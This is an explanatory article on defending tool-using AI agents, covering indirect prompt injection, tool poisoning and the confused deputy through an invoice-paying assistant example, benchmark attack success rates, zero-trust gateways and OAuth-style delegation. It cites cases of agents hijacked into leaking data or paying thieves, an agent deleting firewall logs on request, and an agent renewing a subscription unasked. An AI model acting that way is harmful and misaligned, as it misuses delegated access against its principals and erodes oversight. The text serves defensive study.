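# Zero-trust architectures and trust graphs as defences for AI agents that use tools and outside data

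## What goes wrong when an agent trusts what its tools return?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as a search engine, a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Companies give agents credentials for these tools so that they can do office work without a person at every step. But the same agents also read text written by strangers, and someone who gets the right words into an email or a web page may be able to use an agent's access for their own purposes.

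Engineers have proposed two broad families of defence. Zero trust, a design that began in network security, does not accept a request just because of where it comes from. For agents, this means checking each action outside the model, on the assumption that an attacker may already control the model. The second family uses signed credentials and trust graphs (networks that record who vouches for, relies on or delegates to whom) to establish who is behind a tool, a message or another agent. What either can do depends on how the attacks work, and the attacks start from the loop in which an agent calls tools and acts on what they return.

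### The loop and its single stream of text

Suppose a company runs an accounts assistant, and a manager asks it to pay this month's supplier invoices from the company mailbox. Around the language model sits an ordinary program, which engineers call the harness. The two work in turns:

1. The harness assembles one long text from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the manager's request.
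2. The model takes this text as input and produces more text. Its output may include a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and the values to give it, such as a mailbox search for invoices.
3. The harness recognises the call and carries it out, using credentials that the company gave it.
4. The harness adds the result, here the emails themselves, to the end of the text and runs the model again on the whole.

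The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the manager instead of another call. Twenty invoices could take forty-one calls: one search, twenty emails to open and twenty payments to make. The model only requests each payment and the harness makes it, so another program can still refuse the request between steps 2 and 3.

Step 4 is the risky one because the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the suppliers' emails all end up in the same sequence of text, and the model computes its next output from all of it. Databases once had a similar weakness, when a visitor could type a command into a form field meant for a name. Engineers dealt with that by sending commands and data separately. Language models in ordinary use have no separate channel for commands. Developers mark whether each passage came from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give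 some passages priority over others. But the model learns this priority from examples, as a tendency, and nothing in its design enforces it.

A strict rule against acting on anything in an email would not help much either, because an invoice is a request to act. The assistant has to take the amount, the due date and often the account number from text that an outsider wrote. What the manager meant determines which parts of an email count as data and which count as unwelcome instructions.

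### Injection, poisoned tools and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in data that the agent will read later. The accounts assistant faces mainly the indirect form, since anyone who knows the company's email address can write to its mailbox. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, warns that an attacker need not pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

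Attackers can reach an agent through its tools as well as through emails. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A company or a hobbyist runs an MCP server that offers some tools. When the agent's harness connects and requests a list, the server sends each tool's name, a plain-language description and the format for calling it. The harness gives the descriptions to the model so that it can choose a tool. When the model produces a call, the harness passes it to the server and receives the result. MCP standardises this exchange, so developers don't have to write a new connection for every pair of agent and tool, but it doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are truthful or the results harmless.

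In tool poisoning, an attacker exploits this trust by putting malicious content in a tool's description or results. A poisoned description can do damage even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model processes it at the start of the task, along with the developer's instructions. If the accounts assistant had a currency converter from a careless or dishonest supplier, the converter's description could affect how the assistant handles the mailbox.

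Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. A user without access to those records named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called this a confused deputy, meaning a program that one party tricks into misusing authority that another party gave it. A hijacked agent, like Hardy's compiler, uses valid permissions. The mail system accepts its requests because they come with a correct login from the company's own assistant.

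Three attacks on the accounts assistant show how different such cases can be.

- **Attack A.** An email among the invoices tells the assistant to forward the customer list to an outside address.
- **Attack B.** An email gives a false bank account for a genuine invoice.
- **Attack C.** Criminals have taken over a genuine supplier's mailbox and its signing key, the secret with which the supplier signs messages so that others can check their origin. They send a false invoice.

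Attack A depends on the assistant doing something the manager never wanted. A well-trained model may ignore the instruction, and even if it doesn't, a simple rule that keeps the customer list inside the company would stop the attack. Attack B is harder to stop because the email needs no suspicious instruction. The manager asked the assistant to pay the invoice, and the thief has changed only the account number. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection could pay the thief unless a person or program compared that number with one the company already had. In attack C the signature is also valid, so any evidence of fraud lies outside the message, such as the lack of a matching order or delivery.

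### How researchers measure a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. This rate is easy to game on its own, since an accounts assistant that refused to open any email would score zero but make no payments. A serious test therefore also counts how many of its proper tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack.

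AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests agents by planting an attacker's goals as text in the data that their tools return. Researchers have since reported results on it for many defences. It simulates an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets 97 user tasks across these four settings, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. Each setting has its own attacker goals, and every user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same setting. The bank, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which makes 144 pairs. The four settings together make 629 security test cases.

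After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account for changes, so the score does not depend on another model's opinion. These checks produce three numbers: the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted, and the share in which the attacker succeeds. The first number shows how much a defence reduces the agent's usefulness when there is no attack. If the second number is lower than the first, attacks can still disrupt the agent's work, whether or not the attacker succeeds.

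AgentDojo tests something close to attack A. Its attacker goals reach the agent as planted instructions, so a good score is little evidence that a defence can handle a false fact in a genuine invoice, and even less that it can handle an attacker who has obtained a supplier's key. Results also depend on whether the attacks are static, meaning the testers fixed them before the defence existed, or adaptive, meaning the testers designed or adjusted them with knowledge of the defence. The difference can be enormous. Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences.

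### What the newest models withstand

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, but this training had not solved the problem by late 2025. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a tool-use benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. That was a good result for the time, as rates for rival models ran as high as 92%.

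The 2026 models resist prompt injection much better. Gray Swan runs an Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which it built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark uses attacks from public competitions that worked across many models. The attacks' goals include stealing data, destroying it and making unintended payments. In the edition used for the September system cards, Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeds against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of single attempts and in 1.0% of cases when given fifteen attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% at fifteen attempts for GPT-6 Astra, on an almost identical number of attacks (1,810 against 1,804). Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

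Comparisons over time need care because Gray Swan keeps adding attacks. Schneier (2026) quoted the July figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and two of the models in those figures appear again in September.

| Model | Edition of the benchmark | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% | Schneier |
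| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both look worse in September than in July, probably because the set of attacks is newer, although changes in the test conditions may account for some of the difference. The 63% for Opus 4.5 comes from a different benchmark and allows a hundred attempts, so it can't be compared with Fable 5.1's 1.0% to measure progress.

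The setting matters about as much as the model. Fable 5.1 fails mostly in tasks where it operates a screen with mouse and keyboard, with a failure rate of 4.1% within fifteen attempts. In plain tool use, which is closest to the accounts assistant, Anthropic reports 0.0%. Earlier models also vary by setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in one coding environment, but that on a graphical interface 17.8% of single attempts succeeded and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

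That 0.0% is the best argument for relying on the model, but Gray Swan collected those attacks against other models, and nobody had adjusted them to Fable 5.1. Anthropic also reports an adaptive test for coding tasks. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios it would later attack and allowed it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 90.93% of attempts succeeded.

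Anthropic places a classifier in front of Fable 5.1 that sends requests resembling cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This may overstate the new model's own resistance, because the requests that reached it were the ones that looked least like hacking, and Gray Swan trained at least the previous version of the attacker on earlier Claude models. The overall result still matters to customers, who get the fallback model as part of the product.

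Anthropic reasonably calls this a highly permissive test, since a real attacker rarely knows the target's exact set-up and repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody notices. OpenAI's own test may instead understate the risk. OpenAI reports that Astra resists 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means failures fell about eighteenfold. But the attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose approach OpenAI also used to train Astra's resistance, so Astra should do well against them.

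### From one attempt to many

A small failure rate is less comforting when the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Across all of Fable 5.1's runs on the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic counts five successful attacks in 7,124, or about 0.07%. At that rate, the formula gives a 1.0% chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts, which matches the published figure. The chance rises to about 7% in a hundred attempts and about 50% in a thousand. With only five successes to go on, the true rate could easily be half or double that. But a thousand attempts is a small campaign for an attacker, since emails cost nothing to send and can be spread over many companies.

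The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed against Opus 4.5. With *p* at 4.7%, it predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but testers measured 33.6% and 63%. Some situations are much easier to attack than others, so attempts are not independent events with a single success rate. Suppose the model never failed in 37% of situations and failed on 7.5% of attempts in the rest. The average would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, very close to the measured rates. Real situations surely don't divide so neatly into two groups, but a company whose assistant was in the weak group would face near-certain failure against an attacker who kept trying, and it could not tell from the average rate which group it was in.

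The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It contrasted this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Anthropic's September tests show that such a result can depend on safeguards outside the model. In a newer set of 110 browser environments, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven with Anthropic's additional safeguards off and in none with them on. One of these safeguards inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous. On the adaptive coding test, inspecting tool results alone cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, though at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

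All these percentages concern planted instructions, so they exclude the false bank account of attack B, the stolen key of attack C, and the agent's own mistakes. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, look-alike resources and complicated permissions, where every task could be completed safely. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant cases, and in 4.3% when it had a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 38.0% and 7.4%. It makes little difference to the company whether an attack or a misreading sent money astray, and a check on the payment itself could catch either.

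TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises that application code should check every tool call against what the user is allowed to do, and that a person should approve every payment. The first measure is probably enough to protect the customer list in attack A. In attack C, the person would see a correctly signed invoice from a supplier the company knows, and might well approve it.

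## What does zero trust mean for an agent, and where are the checks placed?

For many years companies put most of their defences at the edge of the network. A firewall kept strangers out, and anyone who logged in could reach many systems inside. An intruder who got past the edge, perhaps with a stolen password, could then move from machine to machine with few further checks. Remote work and rented cloud servers made this worse, because a company no longer had a single edge to defend.

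The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against relying on defences at the network's edge in 2004, and John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name zero trust. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) wrote the standard account, *Zero Trust Architecture*, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its seven principles amount to roughly four demands. A request from inside the company's network gets the same scrutiny as one from outside. The system decides on each access request separately, and access to one resource does not bring access to another. Whoever asks gets only the permissions the task needs, which engineers call least privilege. The company designs all of this as if an attacker were already inside the network.

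Rose and colleagues compare the older design to an airport, where passengers pass one security check and everyone in the gate area is then trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone, and they advise making it as small as possible by moving the checks closer to whatever needs protection.

They define zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, but their third principle grants access for a session, and the check on the requester may have happened only "sometime recently". The difference matters little for an employee at a keyboard, but it matters for an agent. The accounts assistant could make its forty-one calls within a few minutes of logging in, and the email that hijacks it might be the ninth one it opens, after it has passed the check at login.

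### Decision points and enforcement points

Zero trust separates the component that decides whether to allow access from the component that enforces the decision. A policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource, and opens or refuses the connection. A policy decision point determines whether to allow the connection. It can use the company's access rules, the requester's identity and past behaviour, the state of the machine and reports of current attacks. If it allows the connection, it tells the enforcement point to open it and may issue a temporary credential for it.

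These instructions travel on a separate channel from ordinary data, but a language model has no such channel, which is one reason to make the decision outside the model.

The vocabulary of zero trust carries over to agents fairly well:

| Term | For an employee | For the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (who is asking) | The person, their program and their laptop | The manager, the agent and the machine it runs on |
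| Resource | A database or a shared folder | The mailbox, the supplier records, the payment system and every other tool |
| Request | Opening one record | One tool call, with the values in it |
| Session | A period of being logged in | The task of paying this month's invoices |

The subject is the difficult entry to fill in. If the assistant used the manager's login, the payment system could not tell them apart, and the assistant would have all of the manager's permissions. The company should therefore give the assistant its own identity and record whom it is working for, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends. But even a full description of the subject leaves out the text the model has read, which may determine whether the assistant is working for the manager or for a thief.

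### One payment, step by step

Suppose the assistant has read a paper supplier's invoice for £1,840 and is about to pay it. In a full zero-trust design, the payment would go like this:

1. When the manager starts the task, the platform starts the agent in a container, a closed-off compartment with its own files and running programs. It also issues the agent a certificate, a small signed file that ties the agent's name to a cryptographic key and soon expires.
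2. The model produces a payment call with the supplier's name, account number and amount. The harness sends the call to a gateway, which is the enforcement point, and uses the certificate to prove which agent is calling.
3. The gateway holds the call while the decision point checks whether this agent, working for this manager on this task, may pay this amount to this account. The answer can be yes, no, or that a person must approve the payment first.
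4. If the answer is yes, the gateway passes the call to the payment tool, which runs in a separate container. Only this container holds the bank credential. The tool adds the credential and sends the payment to the bank.
5. Network rules limit the connections that each container can open. The payment tool can reach only the bank, and the agent can reach only the gateway and the service that runs the model.
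6. The gateway records the call, the decision and the result in a log that the agent cannot change.

Steps 4 and 5 limit what a malicious tool can reach directly. If the currency converter from the careless supplier ran in its own container, it could not read the mailbox or the bank credential, and it would have nowhere to send whatever it did learn. It could still return poisoned text to the model, so isolation doesn't make the tool's results safe to read.

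The log also needs protection from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six government cyber-security agencies dated 1 May 2026, describes a company that lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad permission to write files. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise companies to keep agents in compartments with no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

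A useful log also has to connect each action to its cause. OpenAI's minimum is a record of who started the work, which agent did it and for what task, the tool and destination, any approvals, and what changed. OpenAI also suggests storing as little of the surrounding text as possible, since a record of everything the assistant read would be another store of confidential data to protect.

### Keeping keys and checks away from the model

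Keeping the bank credential in the payment tool's container prevents a hijacked model from leaking it. A simpler design would put the credential in the model's instructions and let the model write the whole request to the bank. But a model can output anything in its context, so a planted instruction might get it to copy the credential into an email. The thief could then use the credential from anywhere, without going through the gateway, until somebody cancelled it. Without the credential, a hijacked model can still call for payments the manager never wanted, but each call has to pass the gateway, and the calls stop when the company shuts the agent down.

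The check also belongs outside the model, because the model may fail to follow a rule in its instructions, such as "never pay a new account without approval", especially with an attacker's email in the same context. OpenAI's workplace tests suggest that a written policy of this kind does help.

A second model is better placed to review the first one's actions, and the six agencies recommend using one. But the reviewer often has to read some of the attacker's text to judge an action, so an attacker can try to influence both models. OpenAI accepts such reviewers as advisers but says they should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

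Computer scientists worked out what a dependable check needs long before language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource. It has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every attempt, and no program can get round it.
- No program under its control can alter it or its rules.
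- It is small and simple enough for people to examine and test thoroughly.

A gateway meets these requirements only if the agent cannot bypass it. If the agent's container also had an open internet connection and could run programs, a hijacked model might send data out without going through the gateway. The network rules in step 5 are therefore part of the check. An agent that can edit its own permissions breaks the rule against tampering, and the agencies tell companies to prohibit this.

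Language models are far from simple enough to be good monitors, because nobody can inspect one and establish what it will always refuse. The decision point that Rose and colleagues describe may have some of the same problem, since a program that weighs threat reports, past behaviour and the health of a laptop is much harder to verify than a short list of rules. For payments, a company could strictly enforce a short list of rules and use the other signals only to refuse payments that the rules would allow.

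The decision point also becomes a valuable target and a single point of failure. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator with access to its rules can disrupt the whole company through a mistake or an unapproved change, and that nothing can connect if the decision point goes offline. They advise keeping copies of it in several locations and logging every configuration change.

### Agyn, a working example

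*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that puts much of this design into practice. A company defines an agent once, including its instructions, tools and secrets, and each conversation with a user gets its own running copy. When a message arrives, the platform starts a group of containers for that copy and issues it a certificate. By default, the platform shuts the containers down and deletes the agent's network identity after five minutes without activity.

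The agent's program runs in one container and its MCP servers run in others. Each container has separate files and processes. The platform places a secret only in the container that needs it, usually an MCP server's, and never in the agent's container. The accounts assistant's bank credential would therefore stay in the payment server's container.

When the agent contacts another service on the platform, the two sides prove their identities to each other before any application code runs. The platform refuses every connection that its policies don't explicitly permit. A gateway reads the agent's identity from its certificate and passes it along, so each later service can identify the agent that started the request. Other rules control which people can configure an agent or join its conversations.

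Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach services it has no permission to use. They work for the company that makes Agyn and report no attack tests. Their evidence is the architecture and a table comparing Agyn with four other platforms on seven features. Only Agyn has all seven. The claim about credentials seems sound for secrets that stay in a tool's container, as long as the tool never returns one in its results.

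Other parts look less secure as described. The containers belonging to one agent share a local network connection, so a malicious tool might be able to call the others directly unless each of them checks who is calling. The agent's saved files survive the shutdown and come back with the next message, so deleting the container would not remove an instruction planted in them. The access rules cover which services an agent can reach and who can use the agent, but Benkovich and Valkov describe no check on the contents of a tool call, such as whether an account number is the right one.

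### What governments and companies recommend

The six agencies come from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work requires.
- Design and configuration risks include permissions that a system checks once at start-up and then keeps accepting.
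- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in a harmful way, such as turning off security updates to avoid a restart.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one component's error can spread to the rest.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out afterwards which agent or decision caused a mistake.

One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the accounts assistant. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look legitimate because everything happened under a trusted agent's name. The agencies call this a confused deputy, a pattern Hardy described in 1988.

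They recommend giving each agent a cryptographic identity and short-lived credentials, keeping a register of approved agents, and having a central decision point check every request while the agent runs. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, the accounts assistant could perhaps sort the invoices but should not pay them.

In *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), announced on 27 May, Anthropic instead expects organisations to deploy autonomous agents and grades the protection they need in three tiers. The following summary comes from Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026).

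| | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Small teams and early deployments | Most organisations | Regulated industries, national security and other high-stakes uses |
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens | Certificates, with both sides proving who they are | Keys held in dedicated hardware |
| Access | Permissions by role, with refusal as the default | Rules that consider context, with temporary extra rights | A new decision at every action, and rights that expire when the work is done |
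| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A separate sandbox for each agent | Hardware protection for data in use |

(Anthropic's announcement names the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but the controls matter more than the labels.)

The two sets of advice differ most in the access row. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a central decision on each request as general good practice. In Anthropic's scheme, as Pomerium describes it, only the top tier requires a new decision for every action, and Pomerium calls that tier aspirational for most organisations. A company could therefore follow Anthropic's advice for a typical business and still rely partly on permissions granted before the agent opened a hostile email. But Anthropic treats human approval as essential for consequential actions at any tier, so an assistant that pays invoices should still need a person to approve a payment.

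Pomerium reports that Anthropic treats network barriers as only a backstop, because an intruder can pass through a barrier if the services behind it accept any caller. Each service should therefore check the caller itself. The shared local connection in Agyn would need this kind of check.

According to the notes in jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, Anthropic also proposes judging a control by whether it makes an attack impossible or only tedious, since tedium does little to stop an automated attacker that can keep trying indefinitely. This is sensible advice about credentials and network paths, but it may undervalue limits on repeated attempts. An attacker's chance of success grows with every try, so a limit that really held the attacker to fifteen attempts in total would be worth having, although a daily limit would only delay the attack.

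The agencies and Anthropic have different interests. The agencies are responsible for protecting governments and critical infrastructure, and they gain little when a company saves time on its invoices. Anthropic sells the agents and uses its announcement to promote another of its products, Claude Security. Pomerium sells access gateways, so it also benefits if companies take the guide seriously.

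Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, has a fair reply to the advice about low-risk tasks. *Zero risk isn't the job* argues that when security teams refuse requests for agents, employees connect them anyway, and the security teams have no record of what the agents do. Clinton has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but most people who have worked in a large office will find it plausible. On the other hand, Resilient Cyber points out that agents are arriving in organisations that have not finished setting up zero trust even for their human staff. These organisations have good reason to start small.

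The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because the agencies don't advise refusing agents altogether. The assistant could read the invoices and prepare the payments, and a person could then release them. That gives the staff a tool they will use, though it saves less time than intended.

### When a hijacked agent has valid credentials

The assistant can pass all of these identity checks and still pay a thief. The certificate proves that a request came from the accounts assistant, but not whose instructions the assistant was following. Zero trust was developed to deal with stolen passwords and intruders on the network, and checking who is making a request helps a lot against both. A hijacked agent passes those checks because it is the genuine agent, running on the right machine with permissions that the company meant it to have.

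Rose and colleagues accept much of this objection. In their example, an attacker with the credentials and computer of a human resources employee may still be able to open the employee database. They also warned in 2020 that an attacker could trick a software agent into performing a task the attacker had no right to perform, although they meant agents that manage network security. Anthropic also concedes in its announcement that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

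Monitoring for unusual behaviour helps in some cases. If the assistant suddenly requested every customer record, a system that tracked its normal activity could refuse the request. One false account number among twenty ordinary payments would be much harder to notice. Detection also has to lead to a refusal. Microsoft warns that an agent can be flagged as compromised in the logs and still have access to the resource, and it recommends an access policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents.

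It is better to check each action and the values in it than to rely on a check at login. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* also recommends continuous control while the agent runs. For the accounts assistant, the decision point would examine the payee, account number and amount of every payment, and a valid certificate would only qualify the request for that examination. OpenAI advises placing such controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment system itself should enforce a spending threshold even if the gateway has already checked it.

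I think of the limits of this reply as a question of information.

The decision point can compare an amount with a limit because it has both numbers. It can recognise a wrong account number only if it has the right one from a source that the attacker doesn't control. Judging whether a payment serves the manager's purpose is harder still. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract. To catch this, a rule would have to describe the task as well as the payment, and narrowing permissions to a task is a separate problem.

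Attack A, the email asking for the customer list, is the easiest of the three to stop. Paying invoices doesn't require the list, so under least privilege the assistant would have no access to it. If it did need access, the gateway could refuse to send messages outside the company. This is harder when the assistant also has to write to suppliers, because the gateway must then allow some outside addresses. OpenAI warns that reading sensitive data and sending messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they create a route for a leak.

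In attack B, a genuine invoice carries a false account number. The identity check, the containers and the network rules all allow the payment, because the right agent is using the right tool to contact the right bank. The decision point can stop the payment by comparing the account number with the supplier's record, provided the assistant has no permission to edit that record. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a person would need to confirm a new number with the supplier, using contact details the company already had.

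The same comparison may catch attack C if the criminals ask for payment to a new account. It fails if an employee has already updated the record in response to a correctly signed request from the supplier. A spending limit would then reduce the loss, and the company could use the log to find which payments to dispute. The decision point could refuse the false invoice only if it required a matching order and delivery record that the criminals could not also create.

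## How does an agent prove who it is and whose authority it carries?

The certificate that the accounts assistant receives at start-up lets the payment system check which program is calling. The payment system must also verify whose money the assistant may spend, and up to what limit. It can't rely on the assistant's own output for this, because an email the assistant read may have influenced that output.

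In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) distinguish authentication, which confirms who is asking, from authorisation, which determines what that party may do. They want any service that deals with an agent to be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it log in as its user, but then the service can't verify who the agent is or whose authority it carries. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and opens the whole patient record, including a specialist's video. The agent can process only text, so it suggests a diagnosis without the video and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor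 overlooks. If the portal had identified the user as a text-only agent, it could have requested that a person review the video.

An agent that logs in with its user's credentials impersonates that user. Under delegation, the agent presents its own identity and evidence of what the user has permitted, so the company can withdraw the agent's access without locking the user out.

### An identity for a running program

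A program can't confirm a login with a phone as a person can, and anyone who copies its files also gets any password stored in them. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that gives programs an identity, called a workload identity, without a stored password.

When the assistant's container starts, it requests a certificate from a small service on the same machine. The service uses the operating system to identify the program making the request, then checks that program against a register that the company's engineers keep. If they match, the service issues a certificate. The certificate usually expires within hours, so a thief who copied its key would have to use it quickly. The service replaces the certificate automatically.

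This certificate contains no permissions. The assistant needs something else to show what the manager has allowed, and most systems use an access token.

### What an access token permits

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to another. In an example from South and colleagues, a traveller wants an online calendar to read their itinerary from an airline. Without OAuth, the traveller might have to give the calendar their airline password. OAuth lets them instead log in at an authorisation server that the airline accepts and approve the request there. The server then issues an access token to the calendar.

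The token's scope lists the permitted operations, such as reading bookings. Its audience is the server that may accept it, so a token for the airline is useless at a bank. It also has an expiry time, after which every server should refuse it.

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The authorisation server can make a stolen token useless by tying it to a key that only the rightful holder has. Anyone using the token then has to prove they have the key, either while setting up the connection (mutual TLS) or by signing each request (DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession).

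South and colleagues extend OAuth to agents. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and signs a delegation token. This token refers to the user's identity token and to another token that describes the agent, for example by noting that it can process only text. It also includes limits and an expiry time. South and colleagues warn against writing the limits only in plain language, because a phrase like "sensitive data" is too ambiguous to enforce. They suggest that a model could translate the user's wishes into exact rules for the user to check before they take effect.

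### One payment through two agents

Suppose the assistant hands each payment to a separate payment agent, which calls the payment server. A simple system would give the payment agent a copy of the assistant's token, and with it all of the assistant's authority. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, allows the system to swap one token for another instead. The paper supplier's invoice for £1,840 could go through these steps:

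1. The manager logs in and approves the task. The company's token service issues a token to the assistant and records the manager as the source of its authority.
2. The assistant reads the invoice and requests a token for the payment agent. It presents its own token and uses its certificate to prove that it is the rightful holder.
3. The token service checks that the request is within the assistant's authority. It then issues a narrower token, tied to the payment agent's key.
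4. The payment agent sends this token to the payment server along with the payment call. The server checks the token's signature, audience, expiry time and key, and compares the payee and amount in the call with the scope.
5. The payment server makes the payment with its own bank credential.

| | Assistant's token | Payment agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The manager | The manager |
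| Who may use it | The accounts assistant | The payment agent, acting for the accounts assistant |
| Audience | The mailbox server and the token service | The payment server |
| Scope | Read invoices, and request payments to registered suppliers up to £20,000 in total | Make one payment of up to £1,840 to the paper supplier |
| Expiry | One hour | Five minutes |

Authority must never grow along the way. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, write this as a rule about sets. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the sets of operations permitted at each delegation, the authority D of the last agent must satisfy

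D ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

A hijacked payment agent could therefore pay £1,840 to the paper supplier and do nothing else. A hijacked assistant could do more damage, because it could request up to £20,000 of payments to registered suppliers.

Token Exchange doesn't guarantee this narrowing, because the token service chooses the new scope and a badly configured service could issue a broader one. Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, build the rule into the token itself. The issuer computes a short code from its secret key *k* and the token's original contents *t*. Each new restriction *cᵢ* then produces a new code:

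s₀ = HMAC(k, t)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a code from a key and a text. Any holder can add a restriction by computing a new code, with the current code as the key and the restriction as the text, and then passing on only the new code. To remove a restriction, the recipient would need the earlier code, which can't be worked out from the later one. The issuer can recompute the chain from its key *k* and reject any token whose final code doesn't match.

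Neither method specifies how narrow the scope should be. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may make this choice. If the assistant chooses the scope after reading a hostile email, the attacker may influence that choice.

The narrowing also applies only within the company's own system. The credential the bank issued to the company may allow payments of any size to anyone. If it does, only the payment server enforces the £1,840 limit.

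Cancelling authority is more complicated when several people use the same agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that cancels single links in a network of delegations. If two managers had authorised the payment agent and one withdrew their authorisation, the agent could still work for the other.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

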